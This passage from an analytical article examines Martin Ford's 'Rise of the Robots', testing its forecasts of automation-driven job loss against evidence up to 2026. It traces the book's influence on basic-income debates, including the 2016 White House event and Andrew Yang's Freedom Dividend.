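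Large cash trials give Ford's claim mixed support. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the most relevant American one. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments made people more interested in starting a business but did not significantly increase the number who did so overall. Women and Black recipients were somewhat more likely to have started or helped to start one by the third year. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, close to the 5 per cent reduction that Ford cites from older North American trials.

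Results from poorer countries are more favourable. Khosla reports that in two trials in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, significantly more adults combined farming with a small business in the villages that received money. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied villages where the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult about $22 a month. They reported in 2023 that people moved from wage work to self-employment and did not work less overall. Villages promised twelve years of payments gained more businesses than villages promised two, although both had received the same amount by then.

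The Kenyan comparison supports Ford best, because the groups differed only in the future income they expected. However, a single large payment worked at least as well as the twelve-year promise, which suggests that villagers mainly lacked money to start with. Americans can borrow more easily, and three years of payments may be too short to persuade anyone to give up a career. Ford warned that temporary trials reveal less than a permanent scheme would. His warning applies to his own hopes about enterprise as much as to fears that people will stop working.

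### Reception

*Rise of the Robots* won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award for 2015, ahead of books by Richard Thaler and Anne-Marie Slaughter. Some judges disagreed with Ford's solutions, but none questioned the force of his argument, according to a Financial Times report cited by the World Economic Forum. The book also became a New York Times bestseller.

Many reviewers liked *Rise of the Robots*. *When robots take over* (Ehrenreich, 2015), in *The New York Times*, praised Ford for not exaggerating. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer called the book indispensable but saw little prospect of Congress adopting its remedy. *Bursting the Optimistic Technology Bubble* (Selinger, 2015) was also sympathetic but warned that forecasters tend to pick convenient examples and ignore political choices about which jobs people keep. Khosla noticed that many of the technologies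 in the book's second half came with the same caveats about cost and scale.

The Citizen's Income Trust reviewer asked whether Ford had fallen for the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any job a machine takes is lost for good. Ford's argument doesn't need that assumption, since he had accepted in 2009 that demand could grow and expected machines to meet it. His argument does fail if people keep an advantage in enough tasks.

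Hanson (2015) was much harsher in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review for the magazine *Reason*. He agreed that robots would probably take almost all jobs eventually, but asked why Ford expected trouble soon. He dismissed the Oxford estimate of 47 per cent because it rested on subjective labels. He added that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines had displaced workers at a fairly steady rate, so he saw no reason to expect a large group of jobs to disappear at once. He thought Ford relied mostly on impressive demonstrations, which had misled earlier generations as well.

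Hanson also complained that Ford never explained why old industries couldn't hire the people new ones didn't need. Ford does answer this in the book, predicting that nearly every existing industry will need fewer workers too, and he describes robots and self-service machines entering shops and farms. Hanson was entitled to ask for evidence of when this would happen. Ford responded to Hanson's criticism on a podcast in May 2015, according to IEET's *Are We Heading for a Jobless Future?* (2015).

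Hanson's final objection is that if inequality is the problem, the government can increase transfers whatever the cause, and the robots are "a distraction". This is a good point about policy, but it helps Ford more than Hanson seems to intend, because it means the case for a basic income can survive even if Ford's forecast is wrong.

### The predictions after ten years

Ford told O'Brien that it might take 10 or 20 years before there were too few jobs for most people. That range runs from 2025 to 2035, so the evidence from 2025 and early 2026 covers only its start.

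So far, radiology has not developed as Ford expected. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that year. Vacancies were also at record levels, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. By then, regulators had approved hundreds of AI products for the field. But radiologists also consult other doctors and talk to patients. Insurers and regulators are reluctant to remove them, and faster readings lead hospitals to order more scans. Ford was right that computers would get good at reading images, but he was too quick to conclude that they could do the whole job.

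His warning about entry-level work has held up better. Erik Brynjolfsson, by then at Stanford, studied payroll records from the company ADP with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They reported in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

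Other researchers found little effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution saw no clear disruption in the mix of American jobs in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations. They ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent on pay or hours.

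These results can all be true, because a fall in hiring among a small group of young workers would barely show in national averages. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms, so a general downturn at particular companies is a less likely explanation. The comparison doesn't fully rule out other causes that affected the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in software hiring. Their study is the best evidence for Ford's claim about young workers, but the technology it examines arrived seven years after his book and so can't explain the weak graduate market he described in 2015.

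The United States economy had about 18 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than at the start of 2015. Unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 per cent throughout 2025 and into early 2026, although hiring had slowed sharply. Labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54 recovered to over 83 per cent, most of the way back to its 2000 level. Wage inequality also narrowed after the pandemic. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew calculated in 2023 that rapid pay rises for low earners had reversed about a third of the post-1980 increase in the gap between them and high earners.

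The exception is labour's share of income, which fell to about 54 per cent in 2025 on the government's main measure, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hanson had bet $1,200 at 12–1 odds that it would not drop below 40 per cent by then. He was right, though Ford had never predicted a fall that large. Hanson was less accurate about the technology. He had estimated from informal conversations with researchers that many branches of AI would need two to four centuries to match human ability, but within about a decade AI models were writing working software and proving new theorems.

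## Policymakers, Andrew Yang and the renewed debate, 2016–2026

On 5 July 2016, fourteen months after *Rise of the Robots* came out, Ford discussed automation at the White House with Robin Chase, a co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar. Denis McDonough, President Barack Obama's chief of staff, hosted the conversation, which the White House streamed live on Facebook.

### The White House conversation

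Chase made the stronger case for a basic income, and wanted one soon because she expected automation to hit workers within five to ten years. BIEN, an international network of basic income researchers and supporters, published the fullest account of her arguments. She thought the American safety net was inadequate now that many people freelanced or held several part-time jobs, and that a regular payment would make their incomes more resilient. She also thought it would free people to do what she called "passion jobs". She had interviewed a cab driver who wrote music for autistic children, and a programmer who slept on friends' couches while he wrote free software for 3D printers.

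Ford was more cautious. He supported a guaranteed income "eventually", once automation made it necessary, but conceded that it was "pretty much off the table" in American politics. In *White House warned of ‘labor collapse’ from robots*, Bedard (2016) quotes him as calling such an income "probably inevitable". Ford agreed with Chase that a basic income would let people do worthwhile things that nobody pays for. In *When Technology Eliminates Jobs, We'll Want a Basic Income*, Hines reports that Ford also complained that a few people at the top were capturing the gains from technology, whereas Americans had shared those gains widely after the Second World War.

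McDonough replied that the government saw no need for a basic income. He knew of Finland's planned trial and hoped to get data from it. But he thought the United States could help people faster by improving its existing programmes, according to FedScoop's *White House*. He also wanted schools to teach more computer science.

In its own article about the event, the White House (2016) named Ford as a speaker but did not mention basic income. It published a chart showing that low-paid jobs were the most likely to disappear, and concluded that Americans needed training for better-paid ones. Ford judged a job's vulnerability differently, telling the audience that almost any work that is "routine and predictable" was at risk, MeriTalk reported. He had applied that test to radiologists in his book. He also doubted the White House's remedy, having argued in the book that more education would not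 create more good jobs.

Obama had already discussed basic income in a June interview with *Bloomberg Businessweek*, without endorsing or opposing it (BIEN, 2016), so Ford did not introduce him to the idea.

### What the administration published

Two days after Ford's visit, Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, rejected basic income in a speech at New York University. BIEN reported that he spoke at the last of four White House workshops on AI. That December, the Executive Office of the President reprinted part of the speech in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

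Furman did not expect automation to make most people unemployable. He thought it would create well-paid jobs that displaced workers would lack the skills to do or fail to find, so he wanted the government to pay for training and help with job searches. He objected to any policy "premised on giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed". He also opposed replacing programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid with a basic income. This second objection does not apply to every basic income, but it applies to Ford's 2015 plan, which would have closed many programmes for the poor.

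The first objection holds only if there will be enough jobs, which Ford disputed. Obama's advisers took his view more seriously than Furman's speech suggests. In a passage headed "The End of Work?", they accepted that AI might someday do so much of the work that society would have to distribute income by some means other than wages. They cited Brynjolfsson and McAfee for this scenario and called it speculative. They suggested job creation, more training and a stronger safety net in case job losses went far beyond anything in economic history.

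The advisers made more use of Frey and Osborne. They gave a range of 9 to 47 per cent for the share of jobs under threat, with the lower figure from the OECD's task-based estimate and the higher from the Oxford study. They pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. If machines took 47 per cent of jobs over twenty years, that would add only about 0.6 per cent a quarter, a tenth of the normal rate. But people who lose a job in normal times can often find a similar one, whereas a truck driver couldn't if machines drove all the trucks. The advisers conceded that much would depend on how concentrated the losses were.

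They were careless with one of the Oxford figures. They wrote that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 per cent of jobs paying more than $40. But their own chart labels these numbers as median probabilities. A median of 83 per cent means that half the jobs in the group have a probability above 83 per cent and half have one below it, not that 83 per cent of the jobs are threatened.

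The Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne worked, announced that the White House had cited their research. Ford does not appear in the reference list, but this is weak evidence by itself because the list also omits several people whom Furman names as supporters of basic income. Furman mentions the conservative writer Charles Murray, the union leader Andy Stern and a group of technologists that included Sam Altman, but not Ford, who had defended the idea at the White House two days earlier.

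### How Yang came to basic income

Andrew Yang founded Venture for America, a non-profit that sends young graduates to work in start-ups in cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. In November 2017 he entered the race for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, with a basic income as his main policy. In VentureBeat (2019), the reporter, not Yang, described the policy as "inspired by" *Rise of the Robots*.

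Yang's own account is better evidence. In June 2018, Murphy asked him how he had first heard of basic income (*Interview with Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang*). Yang replied that he had seen it in articles, but that the first source he was sure of was Ford's book, which "made an impression". He gave at least as much credit to *Raising the Floor* (2016) by Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, which "clinched it". Yang explained that once a labour leader supported the idea, nobody could dismiss it as technologists exaggerating the progress of automation. Ford was a technologist, so he could not give the argument that credibility.

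Stern also influenced the decision to run. When Yang was considering a campaign in 2017, he invited Stern to lunch in New York and asked whether anyone was running for president on a basic income. Stern encouraged him to run, Financial Advisor reported. Stern's book had proposed $1,000 a month, the same amount Yang chose, while Ford's $10,000 a year comes to about $833 a month.

Yang's statement to Murphy meets the test for documented influence because it shows that Ford's book brought basic income to Yang's attention. The proposed amount and the final push seem to have come from Stern. The campaign's website listed Martin Luther King, Milton Friedman and Elon Musk among the supporters of basic income, but neither Ford nor Stern.

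### The Freedom Dividend

Yang called his plan the *Freedom Dividend* because, he told Worth magazine, the name "tests better". Under the plan, set out in *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang2020), every citizen over 18 would receive $1,000 a month, whatever their income and whether or not they worked. VentureBeat gave an upper age limit of 64, but the plan on the campaign's website has none and would let pensioners keep their Social Security as well.

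In a March 2018 interview, Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang*, Yang put the cost of his proposed basic income at about $2 trillion a year. That would cover only 167 million people, but the United States had roughly 230 million adult citizens. The true figure was nearer $2.8 trillion, close to the $2.9 trillion in Reason's *Put 'Humanity First,' Demands 2020 Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang*.

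| Source of money | Campaign's estimate, per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benefits that people would give up for the dividend | $500–600 billion | Includes disability insurance, which people could keep |
| Less spending on health care, prisons and homelessness | $100–200 billion | Depends on people's behaviour |
| 10 per cent value added tax | $800 billion | Exempts groceries and clothing |
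| Tax revenue from faster growth | $800–900 billion | Assumes the government borrows the money |
| Taxes on high earners, financial trades and carbon | The remainder | No figure given |

The growth estimate is the least convincing. It relies on a projection by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning research group, that a basic income would add $2.5 trillion to the economy. Yang planned to pay for the policy mostly with taxes, but he acknowledged to Murphy that the projection assumed deficit spending and that the institute expected a smaller effect if taxes funded it. The campaign also assumed that the government would collect about a third of the extra output, roughly twice the share of the economy that federal taxes normally take.

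Without the revenue from growth, the first three sources come to between $1.4 and $1.6 trillion, little more than half the cost. In 2019, Kyle Pomerleau of the Tax Foundation similarly calculated that the plan would pay for slightly less than half of the dividend, and that a workable version would need a 22 per cent value added tax and a payment of $750 a month.

Most people would still have gained. Even if firms passed the whole tax on to their customers, someone would have to buy $120,000 of taxed goods a year before the tax cancelled out the payment. Many of the poorest would be among those who gained least. Yang gave the example of someone who could exchange $700 a month in benefits for $1,000, a gain of $300 before paying any of the new tax. A well-paid person would gain the full $1,000. Someone whose benefits were worth more than $1,000 would keep them, receive nothing extra and pay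 more in shops.

Ford wanted to close programmes, pay more to people who finished high school and pay less to those with high incomes. Yang's plan instead let people choose between the dividend and their current benefits, attached no conditions, and relied on the value added tax to recover money from the rich. He also justified the payment differently, describing citizens as shareholders in the country who were due a dividend. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about jobs, since shareholders are due a dividend whether or not they work.

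Yang also rejected the retraining that Furman had recommended. Obama's advisers had suggested raising the federal training budget from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, enough to retrain another 2.5 million people. The Yang campaign replied that only 37 per cent of displaced factory workers in a federal programme found jobs in the field they had trained for. It added that a third of the people in a Michigan scheme were still unemployed afterwards, compared with 40 per cent of similar people who had not enrolled. These figures show that retraining helped less than politicians liked to suggest, although people in the Michigan scheme did slightly better than those outside it.

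### Did automation destroy the factory jobs?

Yang argued that the damage had already begun. He told Stephanie Sy in a Carnegie Council interview that American factories had shed five million workers between 2000 and 2015, and that automation had caused 80 per cent of the loss. He thought Donald Trump had won the 2016 election because automation had put voters in Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania out of work.

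Figures of this kind usually go back to a 2015 study by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj at Ball State University. They calculated that American factories would have needed 20.9 million workers to make what they made in 2010 if output per worker had stayed at its 2000 level. The factories actually employed 12.1 million. Hicks and Devaraj therefore attributed almost 88 per cent of the lost jobs to rising productivity.

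Productivity can also rise without new machines, however. If a company moves its most labour-intensive work to China, output per worker at its American plants goes up, and jobs lost to trade look like jobs lost to automation. In 2018 Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, pointed out that most of the growth in measured manufacturing output came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Output in the rest of manufacturing had grown very little. The timing also fits Yang's argument poorly. Factory productivity rose quickly in the 1990s too, but manufacturing employment stayed at around 17 million until 2000, shortly before China joined the World Trade Organization.

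Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots more directly, by comparing American regions whose industries adopted robots at different rates. They estimated in 2020 that robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, far fewer than Yang's figure of four million.

Yang answered in part by agreeing with Sy that most of the displacement came from large stationary machinery, which a count of robots leaves out. Trade doesn't explain all the job losses either. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues attributed about one million of the 5.8 million factory jobs lost between 1999 and 2011 to Chinese imports, including the effects on suppliers. Weak demand after the financial crisis accounts for some of the rest. The evidence supports Yang's claim that automation contributed, but not his figure of 80 per cent.

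Paul Krugman made a broader objection in *The New York Times* in October 2019, citing the slow productivity growth that had also weakened Ford's case in 2015. Ford came close to replying during the campaign, in The Hill's *AI and automation will disrupt our world*. He argued that technology had eliminated solid middle-class jobs while the economy created many low-paid service jobs, which kept unemployment below 4 per cent. Workers who move from an efficient factory to a less productive service job lower average productivity, so rapid automation in one sector could coexist with slow productivity growth overall. This is possible, but it makes the forecast harder to test.

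Ford also cited the share of men aged 25 to 54 who neither had a job nor were looking for one, which had risen from 3 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent. He thought technology was "almost certainly playing a central role". But the increase began well before computers were common in workplaces, and he did not estimate how much of it technology explained.

Ford wrote that Yang was the only candidate speaking honestly about automation. In the article, he endorsed Yang's warnings and praised him for proposing solutions, but did not mention basic income or the Freedom Dividend. Ford had told the White House three years earlier that basic income was politically hopeless, but Yang had since qualified for the televised debates while campaigning on it.

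### Language models and the renewed debate

Yang's campaign warned that a third of American workers could lose their jobs to technology within twelve years, and he talked mostly about truck drivers, shop workers and call centre workers. He ended his campaign in February 2020, on the night of the New Hampshire primary. Shortly before, Stern had told *Financial Advisor* that Yang had done more to promote basic income than almost anyone in American history. Yang was still proposing $1,000 a month in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021).

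Capable language models shifted the worry to office work. According to Fortune's topic page on Andrew Yang, he warned in February 2026 that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 18 months, and in March he called for taxing AI instead of labour. The tax proposal continues his earlier case for a value added tax, which he had defended by arguing that nobody can collect income tax from software.

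Ford published a new edition of *Rise of the Robots* on 2 June 2026, adding extensive material on generative AI, robotics and how individuals and society can prepare. In August he presented his current argument in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published by In These Times. He had needed a thought experiment to introduce mass unemployment in 2009, but he could now quote executives who expected it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years, and Jim Farley of the Ford Motor Company had predicted that it would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

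Ford's newer argument is that companies investing in AI will eventually need a return, and that the most obvious source is what their customers now spend on salaries. He puts the combined investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $410 billion in 2025, far more than AI was earning. OpenAI had estimated that it would lose about $5 billion in 2024. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, openly describes the opportunity as the roughly $18 trillion that American workers earn each year.

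AI companies have a strong motive to automate jobs because they need a return on their investment, but they may not be able to do it, or may not keep the savings. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition will push prices towards the cost of running them, and most of the $18 trillion will go to customers and their shareholders. Mechanize's calculation is also made from the point of view of a single firm. The $18 trillion is a cost to employers, but it is also most of what households have to spend, and Ford's purchasing-power argument is based on this conflict. Ford concludes that a "new social contract" will become inevitable.

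AI executives have made their own proposals for sharing the gains from automation. Altman announced in January 2016 that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, would fund a study of basic income. He could have read *Rise of the Robots*, published eight months earlier, but the timing doesn't show that it influenced him. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and private land, to be distributed to every adult. Companies would pay their part in shares, which would make citizens part-owners of them, whereas Ford in 2009 wanted to tax the wages that automation saved. Amodei suggested to *Axios* in May 2025 that the government might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from their models and redistribute it.

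Some politicians who share Ford's forecast prefer other remedies. Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. He called for a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. The shorter week is closer to what Jeremy Rifkin recommended in 1995 than to anything in Ford's 2015 plan.
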